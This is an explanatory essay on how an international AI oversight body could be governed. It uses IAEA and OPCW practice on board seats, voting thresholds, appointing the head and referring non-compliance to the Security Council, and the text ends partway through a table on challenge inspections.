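# How an international AI body could be governed: boards, full-membership assemblies, appointment of the head and compliance review

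## The organs of an international organisation and how they vote

An international organisation is a body that states create, usually by treaty, to do something that none of them can do well alone, such as setting common rules for air traffic or checking that nuclear material stays in civilian use. Most have an assembly of all member states and a smaller board of states that meets between assemblies. The board supervises the permanent staff, called the secretariat, whose chief executive is the head. Negotiators who design a new organisation have to decide what each part may do and by what vote, who chooses the head and who can dismiss them, and who judges whether a state has broken the rules. Proposals for an international body to oversee advanced AI raise the same questions.

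*UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) found no multilateral organisation with technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work or training runs, while British and American government institutes test frontier models only by voluntary agreement with the companies. Of the newer bodies, the UN's scientific panel on AI publishes assessments, and the World AI Cooperation Organization still had no decision rules in June 2026, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026). In October 2026, around 400 scientists called for a new body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report news agency, 2026).

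### Assembly, board and secretariat

An organ's official name does not always show who sits in it. The jurist Amerasinghe calls an organ plenary when all the members sit in it, like the UN General Assembly, and contrasts it with organs of limited membership, such as the UN Security Council. He counts the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) as plenary. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate to which an AI agency is usually compared, also has a Board of Governors, but only some of the agency's members sit on it.

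The International Civil Aviation Organization follows the common pattern. Each state has one vote in the Assembly, which elects a Council that works permanently and oversees the secretariat, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024). Assemblies tend to keep the large, infrequent decisions, such as the budget and changes to the founding treaty, and leave routine decisions to boards. The secretariat drafts papers, collects information and carries out the states' decisions, and its officials often swear an oath of independence from their own governments.

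A body that votes on a decision may have less power than its formal role suggests, because someone else may control what comes to the vote. *From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017), a study of 76 organisations, therefore records both who can propose and who decides when an organisation admits or suspends members, amends its constitution, sets its budget, deals with states that do not pay, or makes policy. The same distinction applies to choosing a head. An assembly that can only accept or reject the board's single candidate has much less choice than one that can choose from an open field of candidates.

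### Why states hand decisions to a smaller body

Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, distinguish two ways that states give up control. A state delegates when it lets an independent body, usually the secretariat, act for it, and risks the staff pursuing their own agenda. It pools authority when it agrees to decide jointly with other states, and risks being outvoted. Hooghe and Marks scored 72 organisations on both, as they stood in 2010, and found almost no correlation (0.02). In the International Maritime Organization, states decide by simple majority, which puts it in the top tenth for pooling, but its 300 staff do little beyond secretarial support. In the Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, the secretariat drafts legislation and can take member states to court, but each state keeps a veto over final decisions. Negotiators therefore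 have to settle the secretariat's powers and the states' voting rules separately.

A board falls on both sides of this divide. It pools authority among the states that have seats, but those states also decide on behalf of the rest. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, explicitly count a grant of authority to other states as part of what a country surrenders.

The best-known explanation of why a state without a seat would agree to this arrangement comes from *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001), which treats the features of an organisation as deliberate solutions to its members' problems. One problem is speed, since negotiation gets slower with every additional party. Another is secrecy. States are reluctant to disclose information that could make them vulnerable. An inspection report may be full of such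 information, and fifteen delegations can presumably keep it secret better than a hundred and ninety. Expertise also matters, and the IAEA selects board members from all regions based on their capability in nuclear science and technology.

The last reason is assurance for powerful members. Koremenos and her co-authors argue that states which contribute more will demand more control, and that other members will grant it to keep them in. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues (2006) similarly argue in *Delegation under anarchy* that states are less likely to delegate at all when the voting rules don't match the distribution of power, or when their preferences differ widely.

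Koremenos and colleagues present these as conjectures. Hooghe and Marks's data support them in part. Organisations with many members tend to have more delegation and more pooling, as one would expect if large numbers make unanimity unworkable. But organisations with a broad remit delegate more and pool less, apparently because governments fear losing votes on matters that cause trouble at home. This association comes from a single year's data, so it is limited evidence, but it suggests that governments would accept majority voting more readily in an AI agency with a narrow task than in one with a mandate over AI in general.

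Economists describe such risks in terms of a principal, which grants authority and can take it back, and an agent, which acts on the principal's behalf. Hawkins and colleagues call it slack when the agent does something the principal does not want, either by making too little effort or by shifting policy towards its own preferences. They distinguish discretion, the freedom the principal writes into the mandate, from autonomy, the freedom the agent has in practice once all the controls are in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council kept pressing them for particular results.

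Capture can therefore come from above as well as from outside, and a small board makes it easier because there are fewer governments to win over. The second risk is lasting exclusion. By 2001, as Koremenos and her co-authors noted, Japan and Germany had still not managed to undo the 1944–45 decision that left them without permanent seats on the Security Council. The third is a lack of legitimacy. *Procedures of decisionmaking and the role of law in international organizations* raises the question of whether the Council can legislate on terrorism and nuclear non-proliferation for the whole world. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI, listing among the field's problems that developed countries dominate the discussion and so raise the cost of compliance for latecomers.

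### The three steps of compliance review

Checking whether a state has kept its word involves three jobs: establishing what the state did, judging whether that breaches its obligations, and deciding what happens next. The response could be a warning, a loss of voting rights, sanctions, or a referral to another body that can impose them.

One organ could gather information, judge compliance and punish violations, but states often divide these tasks. Koremenos and colleagues point out that an agency may gather information centrally without any power to judge or punish. At the World Trade Organization, panels judge disputes centrally, and the injured state then retaliates by itself within limits the organisation authorises. Under the OECD's convention against bribery, a central system inspects whether states police their own firms, and national courts handle enforcement. The IAEA cannot enforce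 compliance itself, so it reports non-compliance to the Security Council, which can.

Dividing the work appeals to governments that will accept inspectors but would never accept an inspector with the power to sanction them. It also gives a suspected state several chances to escape, because a case has to pass every step and the state needs enough supporters at only one of them to block it. Hooghe and colleagues follow similar logic when they score a final decision by the organ with the least majoritarian voting rule, because members have the most control over the outcome there.

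The first two steps are both unreliable for AI. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination warns that AI systems are more diffuse and decentralised than aeroplanes, ships or fissile material, and that some are open-source, so assessing them in advance is a different kind of task. An international body also cannot count on governments to have the facts. Lee and Hedlin (2026) note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Whoever judges breaches also needs a rule to apply, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts only one binding international instrument on AI.

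### Counting the votes

The voting rule of the organ responsible for a step determines how many allies a state needs to get the result it wants. For example, a hypothetical board of fifteen states might vote on whether another state has broken its obligations, with seven voting yes, three voting no and five abstaining.

A majority of all members can be harder to reach than two-thirds of those voting. Many rulebooks require a majority of members "present and voting", which normally excludes abstainers. Suppose a body has fifteen member states, and on a motion to adopt a finding seven vote yes, three vote no and five abstain. Only ten states count as voting, so the motion passes under a simple majority rule, which takes six votes, and under a two-thirds rule, which takes seven. If the rulebook instead requires a majority of all fifteen members, the motion needs eight votes and fails by one.

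Under "present and voting", an abstention reduces the number of votes counted, so a motion needs fewer yes votes to pass. Under "all members", it has the same effect as a no vote, without the diplomatic consequences of casting one. If two of the five abstainers vote no instead, the count becomes seven to five. The two-thirds rule then requires eight of the twelve votes, so the motion fails even though it has lost no supporters.

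The blocking minority is the smallest group whose opposition defeats a proposal. Its size is the number of votes that count, minus the yes votes needed, plus one. If all fifteen states vote, a two-thirds rule requires ten yes votes, so six states can block a proposal (15 − 10 + 1). If ten vote, it requires seven, so four can block.

| Rule | Yes votes needed | Result with 7 yes, 3 no, 5 abstaining | Blocking minority |
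|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, present and voting | 6 of the 10 cast | Passes | 8 if all fifteen vote; 5 if ten vote |
| Two-thirds, present and voting | 7 of the 10 cast | Passes | 6 if all fifteen vote; 4 if ten vote |
| Majority of all members | 8 | Fails | 8, counting abstentions and absences |
| Two-thirds of all members | 10 | Fails | 6, counting abstentions and absences |
| Consensus | None, but nobody may object | Fails | 1 |
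| Majority, present and voting, plus a veto for some members | 6 of the 10 cast, with no veto-holder against | Passes unless a veto-holder is among the three | 1 veto-holder; otherwise as in the first row |
| 85 per cent of weighted votes | 85 of 100 | Fails | 16 votes, however few states hold them |

Consensus means that no state formally objects, and usually that no vote is taken. It is a little weaker than unanimity, which requires every state to say yes, because a state that dislikes a decision can stay silent. The IAEA's board decides mostly by consensus, but its rules also allow votes by simple or two-thirds majority. The option of a vote presumably makes a lone objector more willing to bargain.

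A veto and a consensus rule both let one state block a decision, but they differ in what happens by default. A draft AI treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), uses both. Its council needs consensus for any proactive decision, so inaction is the default. The technical body beneath it can act without prior approval unless a council member vetoes the action, so the default is action. In an emergency, that difference could matter more than how many states it takes to block a decision.

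Weighted voting counts shares, usually financial ones, instead of states, as at the IMF and the World Bank. Suppose the invented board has 100 votes, with 20 for the largest member, 10 each for the next two, and 5 each for the other twelve. Seven states in favour could then hold anything from 35 to 60 votes, so whether they had a simple majority would depend on which seven they were. Under an 85 per cent rule, even 60 votes would fall far short. The largest member could block a decision alone, as could the two middle members together or any four of the small ones.

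Hooghe and colleagues score these rules by how far states have pooled their authority: 0 where each state decides for itself, 0.33 for consensus or unanimity, 0.66 for a supermajority and 1 for a majority. They give simple and absolute majorities the same score, although the two can produce very different results, as the invented board shows. They multiply the score by 0.375 if a decision binds only conditionally and only the states that ratify it, because a government that loses such a vote can often ignore the result.

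### The Security Council and its veto

The UN Security Council, the organ responsible for international peace and security, has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A decision on substance needs at least nine yes votes and no vote against from any permanent member. One permanent member can therefore veto a decision by voting no, and any seven members can block one by voting no or abstaining. An abstention does not count towards the nine, so for an elected member it has the same effect as a no vote. A permanent member can abstain to withhold its support without vetoing the decision.

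Each of the five permanent members can also block any change to this arrangement, including the removal of its own veto. The textbook chapter *International Organizations as Political Systems* explains that revising the UN Charter takes two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent ones.

A new organisation could not simply leave out the veto, because states' reasons for wanting one are not confined to the circumstances of 1945. Koremenos and colleagues expect states to want more power to block decisions when they are unsure of the consequences of cooperation, since a veto insures them against surprises. Advanced AI is about as uncertain a subject as governments have tried to regulate, so demand for vetoes would probably be strong. A large membership is a reason to limit them, because every additional veto makes deadlock more likely.

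The Security Council has so far not had to apply its voting rules to AI. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists meetings on the subject in July 2023, December 2024 and April 2025, all without a vote. But if an AI agency referred its findings to the Council as the IAEA does, the United States and China, where most of the leading developers work, could each veto sanctions against themselves, even if the agency's board had unanimously found a breach.

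## The International Atomic Energy Agency: a strong board and referral to the Security Council

The IAEA both promotes and inspects civilian nuclear technology. Its 1956 Statute leaves most decisions to a board, which now has 35 members. The board has reported Iran to the UN Security Council twice, in February 2006 and in September 2026. The first report led to years of sanctions. After the second, Russia and China voted against putting the matter on the Council's agenda.

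### How states get a seat on the board

Under Article VI of the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board of Governors designates part of the next Board, and the General Conference, the agency's assembly, elects the rest. The Board first picks the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of uranium and other raw nuclear material. It then adds the most advanced member from any of the Statute's eight areas of the world that has none of the ten. In practice the ten come from five areas, so Latin America, Africa, and South East Asia and the Pacific get one designated member each, for a total of thirteen.

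The Conference elects the other 22 members. Latin America has five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia two, South East Asia and the Pacific one, and the Far East one. The remaining two are shared among the African and Asian areas. Elected members serve for two years and cannot stand for the following term. Designated members serve for one year, but the Board, which includes them, can designate them again every year.

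The method had critics from the start. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the negotiations drawn from the agency's archives, quotes Israel's complaint that no major organisation had "so tortuous a method" of choosing its governing body. India's delegate warned that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation". India then received a designated seat itself, as the most advanced state in South Asia. Belgium, a large uranium producer at the time, replied that producers deserved seats by right because the agency could not exist without their contributions. Koremenos and her co-authors would expect this exchange of seats for contributions.

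By 1969 the United States was already calling the states designated to the Board "11 de facto permanent members". Since 2015 Iran has complained at the General Conference about the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states. The United Kingdom has answered that the Board is the agency's highest policy-making body.

States have never agreed on how to measure "most advanced". Egypt argued in 1956 that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. In 1988, Mayhew recounts, a working group tested six formulas for allocating the seats and concluded that no single factor was enough. In the 1990s a group of experts found a fair amount of support for a list of criteria but could not agree on how much each should count. The lack of a formula presumably favours whichever states held designated seats the year before. A body that reserved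 seats for the states most advanced in AI would face the same problem in weighing chips, models and researchers, and would do well to agree on the weights before any state held a seat it wanted to keep.

Once states had seats, changing the formula became very slow. Three amendments have expanded the Board from 23 members to 35. A fourth, which the Conference approved in 1999, would add five designated and three elected seats, but two-thirds of all members must accept it. By 2025, only 68 of the required 120 had done so. The required number rises as the agency grows, and was 96 in 2007. States have been accepting the amendment at a rate of fewer than two a year, so the remaining 52 acceptances would take more than 26 years even if no new members joined.

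The 1999 amendment also cannot take effect until the Board and the Conference each approve, by 90 per cent of those voting, a list that assigns every member to an area. They have never adopted such a list. Arab members said in 1998 that they would not accept Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before a peace settlement, and the 90 per cent rule in effect lets them block any list that places it there.

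Without a list, each regional group decides whom to admit, and a state that no group admits cannot stand for election. Twelve members still had no group in September 2026. Kazakhstan tried for three decades to join one and got into the Far East group only in 2025, after announcing that it would run against the Philippines, whose turn it was for the seat.

### What the General Conference can and cannot decide

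Each member has one vote in the Conference, which meets once a year. It can discuss anything within the scope of the Statute and make recommendations, but it shares nearly all its binding decisions with the Board.

| Matter | Board | General Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Board seats | Designates thirteen members | Elects 22 members |
| Budget | Submits the estimates, by a two-thirds vote | Approves them by two-thirds, or sends them back with recommendations |
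| New members | Recommends | Approves |
| Director General | Appoints | Approves |
| Breach of nuclear obligations | Makes the finding and reports it to the Security Council | No vote |
| Suspension of a persistent violator | Recommends | Decides, by two-thirds |
| Amendments to the Statute | Comments | Approves by two-thirds, before ratification by two-thirds of all members |
| Other matters | Decides | Recommends, or decides if the Board refers the matter to it |

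The Conference therefore has the final vote on the budget, membership and the choice of head, but the Board controls what comes to that vote. The Conference can reject a proposed budget or candidate for head, but it cannot write its own budget or appoint somebody else.

The Board has the final say within the agency on compliance. The General Conference approves the agency's reports to the United Nations, but Article V expressly excludes reports of non-compliance. A state therefore cannot appeal the Board's finding to the full membership, and a majority of members cannot refer a case to the United Nations if the Board declines to.

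The founders also had a reason not to rely on assembly elections to spread seats fairly. In the agency's early years, the Conference repeatedly failed to elect African candidates. It failed again in 1961, at the same session that approved two more elected seats to improve the representation of Africa, the Middle East and Latin America. The Board had to invite Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote. Fixed regional quotas later solved this particular problem.

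### Appointing the Director General

The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the Conference's approval. The Statute does not limit the number of terms. Most Board decisions need only a simple majority, but the Statute lets the Board require a two-thirds majority for other questions, and the Board has done so for this appointment.

The 2009 contest to succeed Mohamed ElBaradei as Director General shows how much the two-thirds requirement matters. In March the Board voted on two candidates, Yukiya Amano of Japan, backed by most Western states, and Abdul Minty of South Africa, backed by many developing ones. Amano led but finished one vote short of two-thirds, so the Board reopened nominations.

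The Board tried again on 2 July. Luis Echávarri of Spain had joined the race but dropped out after the first ballot. Further ballots between Amano and Minty produced no winner, and the Board finally voted on Amano alone. He received 23 votes in favour and 11 against, with one abstention.

Amano won with 23 votes because one of the Board's 35 members abstained, which lowered the two-thirds threshold from 24 to 23. If that state had voted no, he would have fallen one vote short. Twelve states can block a candidate under this rule, so neither the Western states nor the developing ones could impose a head on the other group. The rule also led to a deadlock of more than three months. The Conference approved Amano by acclamation that September.

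Article VII of the Statute places the Director General "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board, but the Statute contains no procedure for dismissing him. It makes him responsible for appointing the staff and forbids him to take instructions from any government.

Rafael Grossi, the current head, used that power over appointments in November 2026, when he proposed Alexei Ferapontov, a Russian nuclear regulator under Ukrainian sanctions, as one of his deputies. Ukraine called the choice unacceptable. Grossi replied that it was a staff matter within his powers, according to La Nación's *Polémica en plena carrera por la ONU* (2026). Ukraine then tried to challenge the appointment at the Board but failed, according to a Russian diplomat cited in Vestnik Kavkaza's *Grossi appoints Russian specialist as his deputy*.

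At the time, Grossi was also running for UN Secretary-General. La Nación reported that nine members of the Security Council had backed him in an informal poll early that month, with four against. Any of the five permanent members can veto a candidate for that post, so while he was reporting on Iran, Grossi needed the goodwill of all five. Two of them opposed the case against Iran and three were pursuing it. There is no evidence that this changed what he reported. But a rule against taking instructions does not cover the head's own ambitions, so a new organisation could also bar its head from seeking another international office for some years after leaving.

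### How a case reaches the Security Council

Article XII.C sets out the procedure for a suspected breach:

1. Inspectors compare what they find at nuclear sites with the state's own accounts, and report any non-compliance to the Director General. No member can demand an inspection of another, as members of the chemical weapons organisation can.
2. The Director General must pass the report to the Board.
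3. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred and, if so, calls on the state to remedy it at once.
4. The Board must report the non-compliance to all members, to the Security Council and to the UN General Assembly.
5. If the state does not put matters right within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of equipment and material. The Conference may suspend a persistent violator's membership rights.

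The last of these steps made more sense in 1956, when the founders expected the agency to supply much of the world's nuclear material. A state that has built its own facilities would lose little from it, so the report to the Security Council has become the sanction governments fear.

Most inspections today rest on agreements under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the treaty in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The standard agreement also lets the Board report a state to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone missing, even with no proof that any has. Otherwise a government could avoid a finding by locking the inspectors out.

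The agency has never had an agreed definition of non-compliance. In practice, inspectors report failures and unanswered questions, and the Board decides whether these amount to non-compliance, so the third step is a political decision by governments about a technical record. The Board can adopt a finding by a simple majority of those voting. The Statute requires 24 members to be present but sets no minimum number of yes votes, unlike the Security Council, which needs nine.

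Article XII.C also sets no deadline. The Board "shall" report a breach it has found, but it can take as long as it likes to make the finding and, as the case of Iran shows, to report it afterwards.

### Iran's first referral, 2003 to 2006

In 2003 the agency established that Iran had hidden parts of its nuclear programme for eighteen years, including work on enriching uranium, which can produce reactor fuel or, at higher levels of enrichment, material for a bomb. The concealment was already non-compliance on most readings of the rules. But Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Tehran and wanted the agency to keep the case rather than refer it to the Security Council, so the Board criticised Iran without making a finding of non-compliance.

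The talks broke down in August 2005. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Venezuela voted against, and Russia and China abstained. The resolution set no date for reporting Iran to the Security Council, which gave Iran a last chance to suspend its work and the sponsors time to win over Russia and China. Both countries voted in favour when the Board decided on 4 February 2006, by 27 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions, to make the report.

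The Council first ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear activities and cooperate with the agency. When Iran did not, the Council imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran went on enriching uranium, and the sanctions stayed in force until a deal in 2015, under which Iran accepted limits on its programme in exchange for relief. The referral therefore turned a finding into real penalties, as the Statute's drafters could have hoped, but it took the better part of a decade to produce a settlement.

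### Syria: a finding by fewer than half the board

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in the Syrian desert. Syria said it was an ordinary military site and cleared the ground. It allowed inspectors to visit once, in 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium. Syria refused to let them return, and in May 2011 the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, reported that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor, which Syria should have declared.

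On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The vote was 17 in favour and 6 against, with 11 abstentions and one member absent. Although fewer than half of the Board's 35 members voted in favour, the resolution passed because the Statute counts only votes for and against, and 17 was almost three-quarters of the 23 votes cast.

Russia and China were among the opponents. They could argue that the building no longer existed and so threatened nobody. They could also point to the low number of yes votes, but they did not need to, since each had a veto, and the Council took no action.

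### Iran's second referral, 2025 to 2026

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. It did so because Iran had failed since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places, according to a later report by the Director General, published by the Iranian outlet Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The inspectors had left by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

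Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding an account of Iran's uranium, and Iran wrote to Grossi the same day to say that the Cairo agreement was over. The link between condemnation and lost access is much clearer here than in June, when the Board's finding came so close to the bombing that nobody can separate their effects. A board that needs a state's consent to inspect it can lose information it would need for later findings when it condemns that state.

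In June 2026 the Board again told Iran to account for its uranium and admit inspectors, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. Western officials had discussed including a referral to the Security Council but left it out, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. The Board approved a referral on 9 September, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted no both times. The Board had the same members in June and September, so at least two states that abstained in June voted for the referral.

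Accounts differ on which breach the Board referred. The Arms Control Association dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to open the bombed sites. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* dates it to 12 June 2025, before the sites were bombed. The September resolution, quoted in Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, refers to Iran's "continued non-compliance" and could cover both. If the earlier date is right, the Board reported the breach almost fifteen months after formally finding it, compared with a little over four months in 2005–06.

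By November 2026 the inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant. The agency could not conclude "that there has been no diversion", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. This reflects missing information and does not show that Iran has moved anything to a weapons programme. The uranium in question is about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. When the Board met on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's (2026) *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*.

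### What other voting rules would have done

| Board decision | For | Against | Abstaining | Yes votes as a share of all 35 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005: finds Iran in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | 63% |
| February 2006: reports Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | 77% |
| June 2011: finds Syria in non-compliance and reports it | 17 | 6 | 11 | 49% |
| June 2025: finds Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | 54% |
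| June 2026: demands information and access from Iran | 21 | 3 | 10 | 60% |
| September 2026: reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | 66% |

All six decisions would also have passed under a rule of two-thirds of those voting, because the states with doubts mostly abstained. Requiring a majority of all members (18 votes) would have stopped only the finding on Syria. Requiring two-thirds of all members (24 votes) would have stopped every decision except the 2006 referral, and the September 2026 referral would have failed by one vote.

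These counts are based on how states voted under the actual rule, and some would have voted differently under another. Abstaining lets a state avoid offending either side when its vote does not affect the result, and some of those who abstained would probably have voted yes if the sponsors had needed them. Still, a rule that counts all members would have made it much easier for Iran's supporters to block a resolution.

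### What the Security Council did with the cases

The Security Council's five permanent members all sit on the Board, so their votes there on a referral indicate how the Council will respond. Russia and China supported reporting Iran to the Council in 2006, and the Council then imposed sanctions. It took no action on Syria, which the Board reported in 2011 despite Russian and Chinese opposition. The two countries also opposed the second report on Iran in 2026, and an analyst at the International Crisis Group told AFP that day that the referral was futile.

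The 2015 deal with Iran included a way around the veto. If one of the parties complained that Iran was not keeping its commitments, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that vote, but Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop them from returning. European governments triggered this "snapback" in August 2025. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany say the sanctions are in force again, while Russia and China say the Europeans had no right to use the procedure.

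The reversed veto protected only one decision, so Russia and China could still block the monitoring of sanctions. The mandate of the Council's expert panel on Iran, which monitored them, was due to end on 26 September 2026. On 17 September, eight days after the Board's referral, eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted to extend the mandate, two abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the extension. Russia argued that the resolution behind the deal had expired in October 2025 and that the Council had finished with the subject, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The United States has since said it will promote a monitoring panel of willing states outside the Council.

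The Council could still hold a meeting. News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its agenda on 27 October by eleven votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Russia and China voted against, but they could not block the meeting because the veto does not apply to procedural questions. Grossi briefed the members on the missing uranium. Referral therefore still gave Iran's critics a public hearing in New York, but very little else.

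Negotiators who want an automatic penalty would have to make every step leading to it automatic, including the budget and staff for monitoring. They would also have to persuade the Security Council's permanent members to give up their vetoes in advance. Russia and China did so in 2015, but only for Iran and only for ten years, as part of a deal they wanted.

### South Korea, Egypt and the charge of selectivity

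In 2004 the Board had a chance to apply Article XII.C to an American ally. South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without declaring it. They had produced only about 200 milligrams, but some of it was enriched to 77 per cent, far above what a power reactor needs. Other scientists had separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s. ElBaradei called the failure to declare this work a matter of serious concern. In November the Board's chairman repeated the concern in a summary of the discussion, but the Board made no finding.

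A few months later, in February 2005, the agency reported that Egypt had failed to declare nuclear material and some experiments, in which its scientists had irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium. The Board again made no finding of non-compliance, though it did find Iran in non-compliance that September.

Defenders of the Board say the cases differed. South Korea and Egypt had done small laboratory experiments, while Iran was building an industrial enrichment plant. South Korea had come forward voluntarily, both countries cooperated with the inspectors, and neither appeared to be continuing the work. Iran had concealed its programme for eighteen years and changed its story as the inspectors learned more. The Board is a political body that has to decide how serious a breach is, and a state that owns up should expect better treatment than one that is caught. If every late declaration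 led to the Security Council, governments would have less reason to come forward.

All of this justifies a milder response, but it does not explain why the Board made no finding, because the Board had already found countries non-compliant without asking for penalties. In 1992 Romania's new government revealed that the Ceaușescu regime had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium. The Board treated this as non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council for information only. It did the same in March 2004 with Libya, which had volunteered to give up a weapons programme. South Korea's case came up eight months later. It looks very similar to Romania's in quantities and cooperation, and the most obvious difference is that South Korea's allies would have had to vote for the finding.

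Before the June 2026 vote, Iran, Russia and China made a broader accusation, warning in a joint statement against "the politicization of the agency", according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. Iranian officials objected that the resolution ignored the attacks on Iran's sites and dealt only with their consequences. Araghchi pointed out that the June 2025 finding came less than 24 hours before the first strikes, and asked whether the agency was again providing political cover for the use of force.

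Iran has a point about the sponsors. The United States helped to bomb the sites and then helped to draft the resolutions demanding access to them, and the Statute does not require a member with such an interest to recuse itself. The suspected state may also vote if it has a seat. But the sponsors' interest does not discredit the evidence against Iran. The failures behind the 2025 finding began in 2019. Iran's ambassador said in September 2026 that safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible", but Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was also withholding information about, and access to, unattacked facilities other than Bushehr.

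Some of the selectivity comes from the design of Article XII.C. A finding of non-compliance obliges the Board to report the state to the Security Council, so governments that think a referral would be excessive have a reason to vote against the finding or keep it off the agenda, whatever the inspectors have established. The Board has loosened this link by delaying its reports on Iran and by sending other reports for information only. A treaty could explicitly separate the two decisions, with technical experts or a panel of judges ruling on whether a breach occurred and the board voting only on the response. The board could still be lenient towards a friendly state, but it would have to do so publicly, after another body had established the breach.

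## The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons: inspections on demand and a dismissed head

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks that states comply with the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Its 193 members have promised never to make, keep or use chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors watch governments destroy old stockpiles and visit chemical plants to confirm that they are not making new weapons.

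The OPCW's assembly reviews compliance itself, unlike the IAEA's, and it can take up questions on which the board is deadlocked. In 2002 the assembly dismissed the organisation's head, a month after the board declined to ask for his resignation. In 2018 it let the secretariat name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, and in 2021 it took away Syria's vote.

### The Council, the Conference and the Director-General

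The OPCW's assembly is the Conference of the States Parties, which meets once a year and gives each member one vote. It elects the 41 members of the Executive Council, its board, for two-year terms. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each region chooses the states that fill its seats and, as a rule, gives some of those seats to the states with the largest chemical industries.

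| Region | Seats | Of these, for large chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and other states | 10 | 5 |
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Asia and Latin America in turn | 1 | none |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

The sixteen industry seats serve the same purpose as the IAEA's designated seats but have been easier to define, because the size of a chemical industry appears in published statistics. The Convention requires the regions to use these statistics, although they may also weigh other factors. The states in each region choose who fills the seats, whereas at the IAEA the outgoing board chooses. The Convention does not bar consecutive terms, so the biggest producers can stay on the Council for as long as their region agrees.

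The Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, for a decision on substance. Fourteen members can therefore block a decision by voting no, abstaining or staying away. The Conference first tries for consensus. If that fails, the chairman must wait 24 hours and keep trying before calling a vote, and the Conference then needs only two-thirds of those voting. The difference between these voting rules has decided the outcome of several of the OPCW's worst disputes.

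The Conference also ranks above the Council. It oversees the Council's work, reviews compliance itself and can hold a special session if one member requests one and a third of the members agree. A minority that blocks a decision in the Council therefore cannot stop the full membership from taking up the subject.

The Conference appoints the Director-General on the Council's recommendation for a four-year term, renewable once. Fernando Arias of Spain, who took office in July 2018, reached that limit in July 2026. The Convention forbids the Director-General to take instructions from governments, and forbids governments to try to influence the Director-General. Like the IAEA Statute, the Convention has no procedure for dismissing a Director-General.

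### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Routine inspections cover sites that a state has declared. For everything else, the Chemical Weapons Convention provides challenge inspections, which drafters of AI treaties have since borrowed. Any member can demand one at any place under another member's control, military or civilian, and the other state has no right to refuse. Article IX and the Verification Annex set the timetable.

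| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Start | The accusing state sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same moment |
| Within 1 hour | The Director-General acknowledges the request; he also checks that it is complete and starts preparing a team |
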